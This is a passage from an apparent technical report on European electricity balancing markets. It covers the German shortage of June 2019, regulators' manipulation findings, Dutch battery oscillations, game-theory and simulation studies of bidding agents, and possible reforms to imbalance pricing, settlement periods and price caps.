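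However, an agent might miss the strategy because the reward for a bad minute arrives up to 14 minutes later and depends on what everyone else does in between. The largest rewards also come from extreme bids, which are rare in the training data, and learned agents have made poor decisions at rare prices before. A designer could remove these obstacles by giving the agent an optimiser's recommendation as an input, as some researchers already do to raise profits. If that optimiser included the battery's effect on the price in each minute, it could give the agent the strategy directly.

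### The German shortage of June 2019

The Belgian and Dutch strategies need a fast battery and good timing. German traders in 2019 needed neither, because the imbalance price was sometimes lower than the price of electricity on the exchange.

Germany required balance responsible parties to keep their schedules balanced in every quarter-hour and prohibited deliberate deviations, but its single pricing rewarded deviations that reduced the system's imbalance. *Passive balancing through intraday trading* (Koch and Maskos, 2020) examined this contradiction with data from January 2016 to September 2018. In 90% of the quarter-hours when the system was short of energy, the imbalance price was above the average intraday price, so firms gained by buying extra energy. Their late trades responded to the published system imbalance and generally helped the grid, reducing both the need for balancing energy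 and the largest imbalances by up to 5% without causing critical overshoots.

The incentive weakened after the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, changed how Germany selected reserve providers in October 2018, as described in the previous section. The regulator made the change because in October 2017 the operators had activated reserve bids of €77,777 per MWh, and the imbalance price had exceeded €24,000. The change lowered the cost of balancing energy, as intended, but this also lowered the imbalance price, which was based on that cost.

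Two safeguards were supposed to keep the imbalance price high enough during a shortage. Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-19-217* (2019), a formal decision on the price rule, explains why both failed:

- **A link to the exchange.** The imbalance price could not fall below the average intraday price for the hour. But firms usually corrected their positions with quarter-hour contracts, which could be much more expensive than the hourly average.
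- **A surcharge for severe shortages.** The price rose by 50%, and by at least €100 per MWh, when the operators used more than 80% of their contracted reserve. If they used other emergency measures or imported balancing energy, they needed less of that reserve, and the surcharge could disappear while the shortage continued.

On 12 June 2019 the highest imbalance price was €376.57 per MWh, for the quarter-hour from 11:45 to 12:00. Energy for the same quarter-hour had traded for as much as €1,300 per MWh on the EPEX exchange. A firm that sold 10 MW at that price without having the energy would have received €3,250 and paid €941 for its imbalance, a profit of about €2,309. A firm that was already short had a similar reason not to buy the energy it lacked. The exact imbalance price was published only much later, but traders could forecast it fairly well from public data, and a commercial forecasting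 service was available.

The link to the exchange gave no protection in that quarter-hour because the hourly average was only €114.05. The surcharge did apply, but in only 10 of the 24 quarter-hours between 10:00 and 16:00, although the shortage exceeded the contracted reserve throughout that period.

The shortage peaked at about 9,700 MW, more than three times the 2,898 MW of upward reserve under contract. The operators used all of that reserve, disconnected industrial customers that had agreed to be interrupted, bought energy on the exchange and asked neighbouring countries for help. These measures covered about 7,500 MW, and frequency containment reserve from across Europe covered part of the rest. *Smart Balancing of Electrical Power* (Doucet, 2022) describes the event as the activation of over 7 GW of reserves, but most of this power came from outside the contracted reserve. Serious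 shortages also occurred on 6 and 25 June.

Bundesnetzagentur considered other explanations for the shortage on 12 June. There was no lack of generating capacity. Thunderstorms over northern Germany made renewable output harder to forecast, but the regulator concluded that forecast errors alone could not explain the size and length of the shortage. The exchange's intraday market also had an announced outage that morning, which the regulator concluded came too early to have had a major influence. Firms' schedule changes and the resulting imbalances coincided with intraday prices well above the imbalance price. This supports the regulator's view that the faulty incentive was one of the causes, but it does not show how much of the 9,700 MW was deliberate.

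Doucet agrees that traders were responding to a misplaced incentive but puts more weight on the wider market design. German reserve providers had to bid a day ahead, while energy prices kept changing until shortly before delivery, and firms had little real-time information about the system. Belgium and the Netherlands published such information and had no comparable shortages. This comparison is suggestive, but the countries also differed in size and pricing rules.

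### What the regulator found

The regulator investigated both how firms managed their schedules and how they traded. In April 2020, Bundesnetzagentur (2020) announced that five companies had failed to balance their portfolios adequately: Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy. It objected to forecasts that included energy the firms did not have. It also ruled that a firm could not manage its position based only on the national imbalance and ignore the current output of its own plants. The findings amounted to a warning, and the firms could challenge them in court.

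Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) reports that the regulator examined more than 100 million trading and balancing records and identified 21 suspicious situations involving three firms. In October 2021 it fined Energi Danmark €200,000 for eight of these situations and Optimax Energy €175,000 for seven. According to its *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021), the firms had offered, shortly before delivery, electricity they neither had nor intended to obtain, which counted as manipulation under EU law because it gave the market a misleading picture of supply. The fines were not yet final then.

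Learned agents are not known to have been involved, and the regulator did not attribute any of the trading or scheduling it examined to them. But a learned agent could find this opportunity more easily than the Belgian and Dutch opportunities, since it would only need to compare an exchange price with a forecast of the imbalance price. Much of the research that Bruninx and colleagues describe on this kind of trading assumes that a trader's own position does not affect the price. An agent trained on that assumption, with no penalty for breaking the balancing duty, would have no reason to stop selling as the shortage grew.

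### How Germany changed the price rule

The operators first responded by nearly doubling the manual upward reserve they bought, from 1,006 MW in the second quarter of 2019 to 1,952 MW in the third. In July, a court ended the new method for selecting reserve providers, and balancing energy prices rose again. Many firms argued that this made further changes unnecessary. The regulator disagreed, because it expected a separate balancing energy market, planned for 2020, to bring prices back down. When that market opened, prices at first rose to extreme levels instead.

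From February 2020, the surcharge depended on all the balancing energy the operators used, including emergency measures and imports, and not only on contracted reserve. The regulator acknowledged that this change alone would not have removed the incentive that existed in June 2019, because the link to the exchange was still faulty.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-19-552* (2020) replaced that link in May 2020. During a shortage, the imbalance price must now be at least

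minimum price = average price of the last 500 MW traded + margin

The average comes from trades in the relevant quarter-hour contract. If these add up to less than 500 MW, the operators include the latest trades for the full hour. The margin is 25% of the average, or €10 per MWh if that is higher. It applies in full when the national imbalance reaches 500 MW and shrinks in proportion below that. During a surplus, the operators subtract the margin from the average to set a maximum price.

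If the last 500 MW traded at an average of €800 per MWh during a severe shortage, the imbalance price would be at least €1,000. A firm that had sold energy it did not have at €900 would lose €100 per MWh, but one that had sold at €1,300 would still gain up to €300. The regulator accepted this gap and said the rule would largely, but not completely, prevent such arbitrage. The operators had based the margin on past trades so that it would cover most of them without making unavoidable forecast errors too expensive.

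The new link may also let traders influence the imbalance price through the exchange. The regulator considered 500 MW enough to stop traders from manipulating the average with one or a few trades. A 50 MW trade priced €100 above the others would raise the average by €10 and the minimum imbalance price by €12.50. That effect is limited, but not negligible for a firm with a large open position.

In May 2021, Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-20-345* dealt with another part of the German imbalance price formula, a scarcity component for periods when the system is under strain. The component was still in the formula in December 2022, according to a description of the price calculation by Amprion, one of Germany's four system operators (*Modellbeschreibung der reBAP Berechnung ab 08.12.2022*, 2022).

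## How agents following the same price signal can unbalance the grid

In June 2019, German traders deepened a shortage because the imbalance price was too low. A correct price can also unbalance the grid if too much fast equipment responds to it at once. When the published price signals a shortage, every battery owner has a reason to discharge, and together they can turn the shortage into a surplus. The price then reverses, and the batteries switch to charging. This happened in the Netherlands in 2024, with swings of up to 1 GW. Simple threshold rules are enough to produce this loop, and there is no public evidence that learned agents took part in the Dutch swings.

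### How a delay turns help into a swing

Suppose an area is 100 MW short, and the owners of 300 MW of batteries all discharge at full power when the latest published price signals a shortage and charge at full power when it signals a surplus. The price is two minutes old when it reaches them, and the operator's reserves have not yet responded. In the table, a negative imbalance is a shortage.

| Minutes | Latest published signal | Batteries | System imbalance |
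|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None yet | Idle | −100 MW |
| 3–4 | Shortage of 100 MW | Discharge at 300 MW | +200 MW |
| 5–6 | Surplus of 200 MW | Charge at 300 MW | −400 MW |
| 7–8 | Shortage of 400 MW | Discharge at 300 MW | +200 MW |
| 9–10 | Surplus of 200 MW | Charge at 300 MW | −400 MW |

The cycle repeats every four minutes. Between minutes 3 and 14, the batteries spend six minutes discharging and six charging, so the average imbalance is (200 − 400) / 2 = −100 MW, the same as without them. But the average size of the imbalance, ignoring its direction, triples from 100 to 300 MW. A 15-minute average does not show this increase. The battery owners' bills don't show it either, because the batteries absorb as much energy as they deliver over those 12 minutes, leaving no net deviation to settle.

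With only 80 MW of batteries, the shortage would shrink to 20 MW and the signal would not reverse, so the response would only help. A longer delay would make each swing last longer. If the signal were five minutes old, the batteries would spend five minutes in each state instead of two. Slower equipment would make the swings smaller. If the same batteries could change their combined output by only 60 MW a minute, the imbalance would move between −100 and +80 MW.

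The operator's reserves cannot remove a swing this fast. A Belgian aFRR provider has five minutes to reach full output, while the batteries in the example reverse every two minutes. Reserve power that started to ramp up during the 400 MW shortage would still be flowing when the batteries switched back to discharging and would add to the surplus.

Settlement over 15 minutes can also reward an uneven response without repeated reversals. Tolstrup and colleagues point out that Belgian batteries can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price signal is more reliable, and then deliver their energy in a short burst. If the 300 MW of batteries discharged only in the last five minutes of the 100 MW shortage, the area would be 100 MW short for ten minutes and then have a 200 MW surplus for five. The imbalance would average zero, so the quarter-hour would look balanced.

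Real responses are usually less uniform than in these examples because owners choose different price thresholds, some batteries are full or empty, and the Belgian price reflects the whole quarter-hour so far, not just the latest minute. The risk grows with the number of fast, automatic systems. Swissgrid (2026) warns that when many wind, solar and battery systems react similarly at the same time, their effects can quickly add up and destabilise the grid.

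### How much battery response Belgium could absorb

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* estimates how much of this response the Belgian market could absorb. The simulator replays the system imbalance of 2023 and goes through three steps every minute:

1. The operator covers the imbalance with the cheapest reserve bids that providers had submitted at the time, and turns to manual reserve only when it has used all the aFRR.
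2. The simulator calculates the imbalance price from everything the operator has activated since the quarter-hour began.
3. The batteries respond to the latest published price, which reaches them after a delay of about two minutes, and their output changes the imbalance the operator has to cover.

Each battery followed a pair of price thresholds and charged or discharged only at full power. It could store two hours of output and could cycle only a limited number of times in a given period. The researchers set the price thresholds using data from 2022, weighing expected profit against the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Owners who ignored risk held 20% of the capacity, moderately cautious owners 60% and very cautious owners 20%. The batteries used fixed rules rather than learned policies, and they did not forecast the price or allow for their own effect on it.

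The study compared the current Belgian price formula with two alternatives that Elia had proposed. Under the current formula, the price can jump at the edge of the deadband (−25 to 25 MW). Suppose the price inside the deadband, which the researchers call the spot price component, is €80 per MWh and the reserve price is €180. A shortage of 24 MW gives a price of €80, and a shortage of 26 MW gives €180. The first alternative blends the two prices and gives the spot component a weight of

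w = exp(−(SI / 25)⁴)

where SI is the system imbalance in MW. The price is then €137 at 24 MW and €149 at 26 MW, so a small change in the imbalance no longer switches a whole group of batteries on or off.

The second alternative averages the prices of automatic and manual reserve, weighted by the volume used of each. If the operator uses 100 MW of automatic reserve (aFRR) at €150 per MWh and 10 MW of manual reserve at €500 per MWh, the weighted price is about €182. The current formula and the smoothed version both give €500.

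With all three formulas, extra batteries helped at first. Balancing costs were lowest with 200 MW of added capacity, about 12.5% lower than with none, and imbalances above 150 MW became less frequent. Beyond 200 MW, overshoots drove costs up again, and from 450 MW costs exceeded the starting level. The minute-by-minute imbalances changed noticeably as capacity grew, while the 15-minute averages stayed almost the same.

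Profit per MW fell steeply until the added capacity reached about 200 MW, and more slowly after that. The batteries still made a profit before grid fees at 450 MW and above. Falling profits slow the growth in capacity, but an investor could still have a good reason to add another battery when it would raise the total cost of balancing.

The formula mattered less than the amount of capacity. The current and smoothed formulas gave lower costs when there were few batteries, probably because their more extreme prices triggered more helpful responses. From 300 MW, these extreme prices triggered more overshoots, and the weighted average gave the lowest costs. The weighted average also avoided the largest gaps between the price published during the quarter-hour and the final price, although its typical gap was wider.

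The favourable part of this result fits Belgian experience. After Elia introduced single pricing in 2012, owners of about 500 MW of small combined heat and power plants, many of them in greenhouses, began to respond to its published data. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, these responses gave Elia up to 200 MW of real-time support. The imbalances recorded in 2023 already reflect such responses, so the 200 and 450 MW in the simulation are additional.

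Both figures are rough. The researchers used only Belgian bids from the year before Belgium joined PICASSO, and bids from abroad would change the cost of an overshoot. They also assumed that Elia waits for an imbalance to appear, but it activates some manual reserve in advance. Their cost figures leave out settlement payments by firms other than the simulated battery owners. Prices in 2022 were exceptionally high because of the energy crisis, so thresholds based on them may have suited 2023 poorly. With only three risk groups, large blocks of capacity probably switched together more often than they would in practice.

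### The Dutch oscillations of 2024

In November 2024, TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 GW in the reserve power it was requesting. It attributed them to market parties responding very strongly and quickly to its near-real-time data. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) quotes TenneT's warning that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent".

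Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the association of Dutch grid operators, presented a chart of the national imbalance in a March proposal to the regulator ACM. It shows the imbalance oscillating with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00. During the same two hours, four large grid connections switched on and off very quickly. The association argues that weather is an unlikely explanation because the four connections switched simultaneously.

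The association measured swings within each quarter-hour by comparing the one-minute imbalance with the 15-minute imbalance. The average difference rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of the increase may be seasonal, since there is more solar power on the grid in summer. Dual pricing, a sign that reserves had moved in both directions, also became more common and applied in 75% of quarter-hours on extreme days.

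The fast switching occurred mainly when prices for downward reserve were low. At such times a wind or solar farm can gain by shutting down and a battery by charging, and both can do so faster than TenneT's reserves can respond. Two industry associations, Energy Storage NL and Energie Nederland, objected to the grid operators' plans but largely agreed about the cause. They attributed the oscillations to the many renewable plants and storage systems that had recently joined implicit balancing and could change their output very quickly.

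Small batteries can add to the effect when one company controls many of them. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025) studies Zonneplan, a Dutch company that uses its customers' home batteries for implicit balancing, and links the oscillations to the sudden and simultaneous spread of this strategy. None of these accounts identifies the software behind the switching, and threshold rules could have caused the switching without any learning.

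The effects reach beyond the Netherlands because the continental grid shares one frequency. According to Netbeheer Nederland, other European operators have often raised the matter with TenneT, and in extreme cases the swings could push the system into an emergency state. TenneT has since taken several measures, including delaying the data it publishes.

The oscillations also made implicit balancing less profitable. In van Rooij's reconstruction of January 2024 to March 2025, Zonneplan's revenue from implicit balancing grew at first but fell from August 2024, mainly because charging became more expensive and partly because dual pricing applied more often. A simulated strategy of selling aFRR, with bids based on day-ahead prices, earned more throughout the period. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the comparison is between a reconstruction and a simplified bidding model. If owners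 switch to selling aFRR as a result, more batteries will follow TenneT's instructions instead of reacting to its data.

Little public evidence shows whether the swings have become smaller, and the capacity that could cause them is growing. *6 GW of Dutch batteries about to get grid access* (ESS News, 2025) reports that developers of 4.1 GW of Dutch battery projects had ordered grid connections as of September 2025. TenneT expects 5 to 7 GW of batteries to be economically feasible by 2030, compared with a Dutch peak load of about 20 GW. A battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance by twice its capacity, so 500 MW of batteries could produce a 1 GW change.

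### A game between two battery owners

Lips and Lens ask whether firms would learn to avoid such overshoots. In their model, a power station fails and leaves an area 200 MW short. Two firms each control 150 MW of fast equipment and must decide whether to respond. If one firm responds, the shortage shrinks, but if both do, the area has a surplus of 100 MW. The table shows what a firm earns.

| Firm's choice | Other firm waits | Other firm responds |
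|---|---|---|
| Respond | Gain of g | Loss of l |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If one firm responds and the other waits, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. But each would prefer to be the one that responds, and without communication they may not settle on who it should be. There is a third equilibrium, in which each firm responds with a probability p that makes responding worth exactly as much as waiting:

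(1 − p) × g − p × l = 0, so p = g / (g + l)

The probability that both firms respond and overshoot is then p². Lips and Lens calculated the gains and losses with a model of the German grid. When firms with slow equipment decide ten minutes into the quarter-hour under German pricing, g is 0.27 and l is 0.11 on the researchers' scale. Each firm responds 71% of the time, and they overshoot in half of all cases. When firms with fast equipment decide after one minute, the loss from an overshoot is larger than the gain, and the probability of an overshoot falls to about 15%.

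The researchers then let the firms learn from repeated play. Each firm kept one score for responding and another for waiting, and updated them using the profit it had made and, in some versions, part of the profit the other choice would have brought. Some firms always chose the option with the higher score, while others favored it but chose partly at random. The table shows how often the firms that chose partly at random overshot, averaged across many combinations of learning settings.

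| Time of decision | Equipment | German pricing | Dutch pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Fast | 15.6% | 14.3% |
| 1 minute | Slow | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| 5 minutes | Fast | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| 5 minutes | Slow | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| 10 minutes | Fast | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| 10 minutes | Slow | 25.5% | 23.1% |

With some settings, the firms overshot more than half the time even after they had finished learning, and they had no reason to change because implicit balancing was still profitable overall. Overshoots could also be more frequent during learning than afterwards. In one example with Dutch pricing, their probability exceeded 10% early on and later settled below 5%. A new pricing rule or a new competitor could restart the learning.

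Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in implicit balancing, however an operator implements it. Their own results are less clear-cut. Learners that always took the higher-scoring option overshot in only 0.1% to 0.5% of cases on average, because one firm usually learned to respond and the other to wait. Learners that chose partly at random often did only slightly better than two firms tossing coins, which would overshoot 25% of the time. Much of the risk in the table therefore comes from assuming that firms keep choosing partly at random, which Lips and Lens consider realistic for both people and machine learning.

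The model also has only two firms, which know g and l in advance and make a single decision per disturbance. It estimates how often they overshoot, but not by how much. This matters for slow equipment, which made overshoots slightly more likely in the game but the resulting swings gentler. A longer publication delay could be counterproductive if it pushes decisions later into the quarter-hour. Lips and Lens suggest a communication channel through which firms could take turns, although competitors could misuse it to coordinate prices.

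### Whether learning reduces the swings

Most of the learned agents described earlier trained on recorded prices that their own actions could not change. If many owners used such agents, each agent would act on a predicted price that the agents' combined response would eliminate. The result could resemble the Belgian simulation, even with more sophisticated decisions about when to save energy.

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* proposes that operators encourage control methods that account for both an owner's own effect on the market and the reactions of other owners. Accounting only for one's own effect does little when ownership is spread out. Suppose 30 owners each have a 10 MW battery and the area is again 100 MW short. Each owner calculates that discharging will reduce the shortage to 90 MW, so discharging is still worthwhile. All 30 discharge, and the area has a 200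 MW surplus.

A single owner of all 300 MW would avoid overshooting because that would reverse the price. With the two reserve bids from the earlier examples, 60 MW at €90 per MWh and 60 MW at €180, the owner would earn the most, about €2,250 over the quarter-hour, by discharging just under 100 MW. But concentrated ownership also creates market power. If the second bid were €1,000, the owner could earn almost €10,000 by discharging just under 40 MW and leaving the rest of the shortage in place.

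Small owners need agents that anticipate other firms' reactions. An agent could learn this from live data without seeing its rivals, because frequent overshoots would make an early response less profitable. In the Belgian simulation, once the added capacity reached 100 MW, very cautious owners earned more per MW than moderately cautious ones. The researchers suggest that the very cautious owners' more extreme price thresholds kept them out of situations where an overshoot was likely. An agent that noticed this advantage would become more selective too.

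However, profit alone would not make agents selective enough. The simulated batteries still made money when there was enough battery capacity to increase total costs. Retraining the wind-farm agents to be more cautious removed only some of their overshoots, and those agents faced only recorded behaviour by other firms. There is little direct evidence on many agents learning in the same balancing market, so it is uncertain whether learning would reduce the swings overall.

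Similar agents are a particular concern because, in the game between two owners, the grid does best when one firm responds and the other waits. Two copies of the same trained network would make the same choice whenever they received the same data and their batteries were in the same state. Their choices would not differ by chance, since such a network normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. Agents from different developers may also behave alike if they trained on the same published prices.

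Shared software is already common among the large Australian batteries that Eschenbaum studied. In Finland, Fingrid's *Changes to balancing service providers and balance responsible parties 11/2025* (2025) lists large-scale use of central control systems among the changes in the market. Central control can also prevent an overshoot. A company that manages 300 MW of batteries could have only a third of them respond to a 100 MW shortage, whereas software that makes the same decision separately for each battery would use them all.

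### When shared data or software fails

A fault in shared data can make agents act together even if they normally behave differently. Suppose the price feed in the first example freezes while it shows a shortage. The 300 MW of batteries keep discharging, which leaves the area with a 200 MW surplus until they run out. That could take up to two hours if they are full and can store two hours of output. If all the agents then detect the fault and stop at the same moment, the area falls back to a 100 MW shortage within seconds. Stopping when the data is faulty protects each owner, but it could cause a sudden change on the grid if every agent did it at once.

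Recorded cases show that each part of such a failure can occur, but none shows the whole sequence. One example is the nine-hour data fault during the Ghent home-battery trial, although that battery was far too small to affect the grid.

A measurement error at a system operator contributed to the largest frequency deviation in continental Europe since 2006, on 10 January 2019 (ENTSO-E, 2019). A long-lasting frequency deviation coincided with one of the brief, regular deviations that occur when power stations change their schedules. Containment reserves and industrial customers that had agreed to be interrupted stopped the fall before it reached the emergency range. TenneT's German company found and corrected the error the following morning. Bidding agents were not involved, but the disturbance shows that wrong data can affect the whole continental grid for hours before anyone finds the cause.

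Forecast errors can also affect many firms at once, because they often rely on similar weather data. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Belgium had a large surplus on 26 April 2025 after a solar forecast error of 1 GW. Implicit balancing can help in such cases, because firms can see the mistake in the published price and profit from correcting it. A wrong price feed is more dangerous, since firms then lose the information they need to notice the error.

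Elia already lets only firms with physical equipment do implicit balancing, and it can tell them to return to a balanced position. Tolstrup and colleagues explain that this is meant to prevent several purely financial traders from making the same error at once, which nobody could correct in real time.

There seems to be no public record of a fault in shared bidding software unbalancing a grid, but such a fault might be hard to recognise from the outside. The Dutch operators could match the swings of 2024 to four large connections, but meter readings show only when a site switched on or off, not which program or data feed caused it.

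## Market rules that reduce these risks

System operators and regulators can change the imbalance price formula, how quickly they publish data, the length of the settlement period and the cap on bid prices. They can also reduce the reward for implicit balancing or require fast equipment to follow the operator's signal. Each change targets a particular risk, but several make another risk worse. Operators have tried some of these changes on live grids, while the evidence for others comes from simulations or calculations based on the market rules.

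### Averaging the imbalance price

When a small, expensive activation sets the price for a whole quarter-hour, a battery owner can gain by triggering it. Belgium's pricing formula only partly prevents this, because it uses either the average price of automatic reserve (aFRR) or the price of manual reserve (mFRR), whichever is more extreme.

Elia has proposed averaging the two by volume instead, and making the transition at the edge of the deadband smoother. In the Belgian battery simulation, which tested these two alternatives, battery capacity mattered more than the formula. The rules in force since November 2024 include the deadband, a cap and a floor, but neither alternative. In January 2026, Tolstrup and colleagues still listed among Elia's plans a review of the formula to make the price reflect the value of energy over the full 15 minutes.

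Averaging weakens the price signal in a real shortage. In the earlier example of 100 MW of aFRR at €150 per MWh and 10 MW of mFRR at €500, a helpful battery would earn about €182 per MWh instead of €500, so fewer owners would respond. A firm that is short would also pay only €182, so it would gain by staying short if energy cost €300 on the exchange. German traders had the same incentive in June 2019. Tolstrup and colleagues describe two compromises. The operator can add a surcharge that grows with the stress on the system, or it can require a minimum volume before an expensive activation may set the price. A 10 MW minimum would stop a brief 5 MW activation from setting the price, although the owner of a large battery could still trigger an activation of more than 10 MW.

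Averaging also fails when neighbouring countries cancel out nearly all of an area's imbalance. If only five of the 225 control cycles in a quarter-hour have a price, and that price is €3,000 per MWh, the weighted average is also €3,000. ENTSO-E notes that a deadband does not solve this, because the area may still have a clear surplus or shortage. It recommends studying whether operators could use the "value of avoided activation", an estimate of what reserves would have cost had the operator needed them. If that value were €80 per MWh in the other 220 cycles, a simple average over all 225 would be about €145.

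### Faster or slower data

Near-real-time data lets small firms take part in implicit balancing. Large firms that also sell reserves already have better information and forecasts. Tolstrup and colleagues argue that without timely data, implicit balancing becomes either a gamble or a business for those larger firms. Elia publishes more data than most operators, including its one-minute price, meter data from the local grids every five minutes, and forecasts of the system imbalance for the current and next quarter-hour, with a probability.

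Belgium's record is encouraging. It has added 14 GW of renewable capacity since 2009 to a system with a peak load of about 10 GW. According to Elia's figures, system imbalances returned to their 2009 level after the shift to implicit balancing, without the operator having to contract more reserve. But Belgium introduced single pricing in 2012 and changed firms' liability in 2013, so these figures don't show how much the data contributed. Germany halved its contracted reserve while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, although traders there had far less real-time information. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mainly credit Germany's liquid intraday market, cooperation between its four operators and better weather forecasts.

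The main argument against publishing balancing data in near real time is the Dutch oscillations, in which many fast systems reacted to the same feed. TenneT responded by temporarily delaying its data. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, report that the delay led to a rapid increase in regulation state 2, in which TenneT has activated reserves in both directions and dual pricing applies. Firms now regard implicit balancing as riskier.

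One possible reason is that owners with older data keep responding after the imbalance has gone, so TenneT has to correct in the opposite direction. The extra risk may still have reduced the swings by discouraging some owners from responding. Nguyen and colleagues give no figures for the increase, and state 2 was already becoming more common before the delay, so the delay's net effect on the swings is uncertain.

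Withholding the data altogether would not remove the incentive to deviate, because German firms forecast the imbalance price from other public information, and a company with many metered sites can estimate the national imbalance from its own portfolio. Secrecy would therefore favour firms with the best forecasting software. It would also reduce the number of independent competitors, which matters if learned agents can sustain high prices more easily in small groups.

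Sweden faces this choice now. A new automated market for manual reserve opened in the Nordic countries in March 2025. The standard deviation of Swedish imbalance prices then rose from €54 to €147 per MWh, and the lowest price reached −€10,000. After the market opened, a government inquiry proposed faster publication, and the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk commissioned the study by Tolstrup and colleagues to examine the proposal.

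They conclude that publishing data will not by itself produce helpful responses. Firms also need predictable prices and a way to adjust close to delivery. Trading within Sweden closes an hour before delivery, compared with five minutes in Belgium and the Netherlands, so a Swedish firm that saw live data could respond only with its own equipment. Sweden also plans to join the European platforms for reserve energy in 2027 or 2028. Foreign bids will then influence its imbalance price, making it a less reliable guide to whether Sweden is short of electricity.

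Elia plans to publish forecasts of the imbalance price to guide responses and avoid oscillations. These forecasts have to account for the reactions they cause. Suppose an area is 100 MW short, and 300 MW of batteries all discharge when they expect more than €100 per MWh. If Elia forecasts €180, all the batteries discharge and the area has a surplus. If it forecasts €90, none discharge and the shortage remains. Either way, the forecast is wrong. An accurate forecast is possible only if owners respond at different prices, so that some intermediate forecast leads about 100 MW of batteries to discharge. Widespread use of the same bidding software would make accurate forecasting harder.

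### Shorter settlement periods

A 15-minute settlement period lets an owner offset one harmful minute with fourteen helpful ones, so shorter periods reduce the gain. In the earlier example, a 10 MW battery charges for one minute to trigger a second, more expensive reserve bid. Discharging steadily instead earns €225 whatever the settlement length. The table shows what the manoeuvre earns under marginal pricing.

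| Settlement period | Second bid at €180 per MWh | Second bid at €1,000 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | €390 | €2,167 |
| 5 minutes | €240 | €650 |
| 1 minute | €180 | €43 |

Five-minute settlement removes most of the gain, because the high price applies only to the first five minutes. The manoeuvre still pays slightly better than steady discharge, and much better if the second bid is very expensive. With one-minute settlement, the owner pays the high price for the minute of charging and earns less than it would from steady discharge.

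Shorter settlement periods also discourage the late bursts of battery output that a 15-minute average can hide. Under five-minute settlement, the last minutes of the quarter-hour would have a separate, much lower price. But swings in output that reverse every two minutes would still partly cancel out within each period.

Shortening the settlement period from 15 minutes to five would impose costs on all firms, including those that never game the price. Meters, billing systems and trading products would have to match the new period. A wind farm operator whose forecast errors cancel out over 15 minutes would have to pay for some of them under five-minute settlement. Sweden's move to 15-minute settlement in 2023 made firms' results more sensitive to short forecast errors, according to Tolstrup and colleagues, and firms needed time to adapt.

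Australia has settled its wholesale market every five minutes since October 2021. Before then, the operator set a price every five minutes but paid generators the average over half an hour. If the price was A$15,000 per MWh for the first five minutes and A$60 for the remaining 25 minutes, the average was A$2,550. A 60 MW generator that started only after the spike would produce 25 MWh and earn A$63,750 for energy worth A$1,500 at the five-minute prices. Generators therefore had a reason to cut their offers after an early spike so that the operator would dispatch them for the rest of the half-hour.

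Five-minute settlement ended that incentive by design. Its effect on overall prices is harder to judge because a fuel crisis disrupted the market in 2022 and battery capacity has grown quickly since. The reform did not remove market power. Eschenbaum's evidence that batteries with the same software provider held back supply comes from 2025 and 2026, well after the change. The reform also took almost four years from the rule-maker's decision to the first five-minute settlement.

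Another proposal would keep the 15-minute period but reward a firm according to the number of minutes in which it helped the system. This would catch the Dutch strategy in which a battery worsened the imbalance in nearly every minute. It would do little about the manoeuvre in the table, because that battery helps in 14 minutes out of 15. Even if the operator paid only 14/15 of the €390, the owner would receive €364, well above the €225 from steady discharge. A stronger version would give more weight to the minutes that determine the price. The operator would also have to define "helping" when several batteries respond together, since each may reduce the shortage on its own while their combined response overshoots.

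### Price limits on the European platforms

The European platforms for reserve energy, PICASSO for aFRR and MARI for mFRR, share a maximum and minimum price. ACER set these at ±€99,999 per MWh in 2020. Before the platforms had properly started, ACER added a limit of ±€15,000 per MWh for their first four years, until July 2026.

In early 2024 the operators asked for lower limits of ±€10,000 until July 2026 and ±€15,000 afterwards, according to Agence Europe's *ACER will examine proposed changes to improve efficiency*. ACER (2024) found that the reduction to €10,000 was not sufficiently justified. The rules it adopted that July kept ±€15,000 as a transitional limit until July 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *Quarterly Pricing Reporting*. Unless a later decision has changed this, the limit has been ±€99,999 since then.

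ENTSO-E's *Explanatory note to the Methodology for pricing balancing energy and cross-zonal capacity* (2024) sets out the operators' case. Operators must usually buy enough energy to restore balance at any price, often from few sellers. Similar bidders also meet every 15 minutes, so the auction is a repeated game, which is one of the conditions for tacit collusion. Over several months, more than 10% of upward aFRR bids exceeded €7,500 per MWh.

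A price limit also reduces the losses from mistakes by people or algorithms. A firm that is 10 MW short for a quarter-hour owes €37,500 at a price of €15,000 per MWh, but about €250,000 at €99,999. The risk of such large bills can force firms to post more collateral, which makes it harder for small competitors to enter the market.

ACER objects that prices should reflect the marginal cost of providing electricity, including opportunity costs. A factory that would lose €20,000 for each MWh it gave up has no reason to offer its flexibility under a price limit of €15,000 per MWh, even if its help could prevent a blackout. Lower limits also reduce the incentive to build equipment that earns most of its income in rare shortages.

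The balancing price limit must also be compatible with the limits on the power exchanges. If it is too low, a firm may prefer to stay short instead of buying energy at a higher exchange price. If it is much higher than the exchange limits, sellers may hold energy back from the exchange, hoping for a better price in the balancing market. Europex, the association of European power exchanges, warned of unjustified arbitrage between the two markets and favoured a smaller gap between their limits. The transitional rule partly addressed this by automatically raising the balancing limit if the maximum intraday price rose above €9,999.

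None of these limits would restrain the ordinary price increases seen in simulations. The highest average price that Poplavskaya and colleagues' learning agents reached for upward energy was €294 per MWh, far below even €10,000. The cap that worked in Kell and colleagues' simulation was only about twice the normal price. A cap that low on a real balancing market would exclude providers with genuinely high costs.

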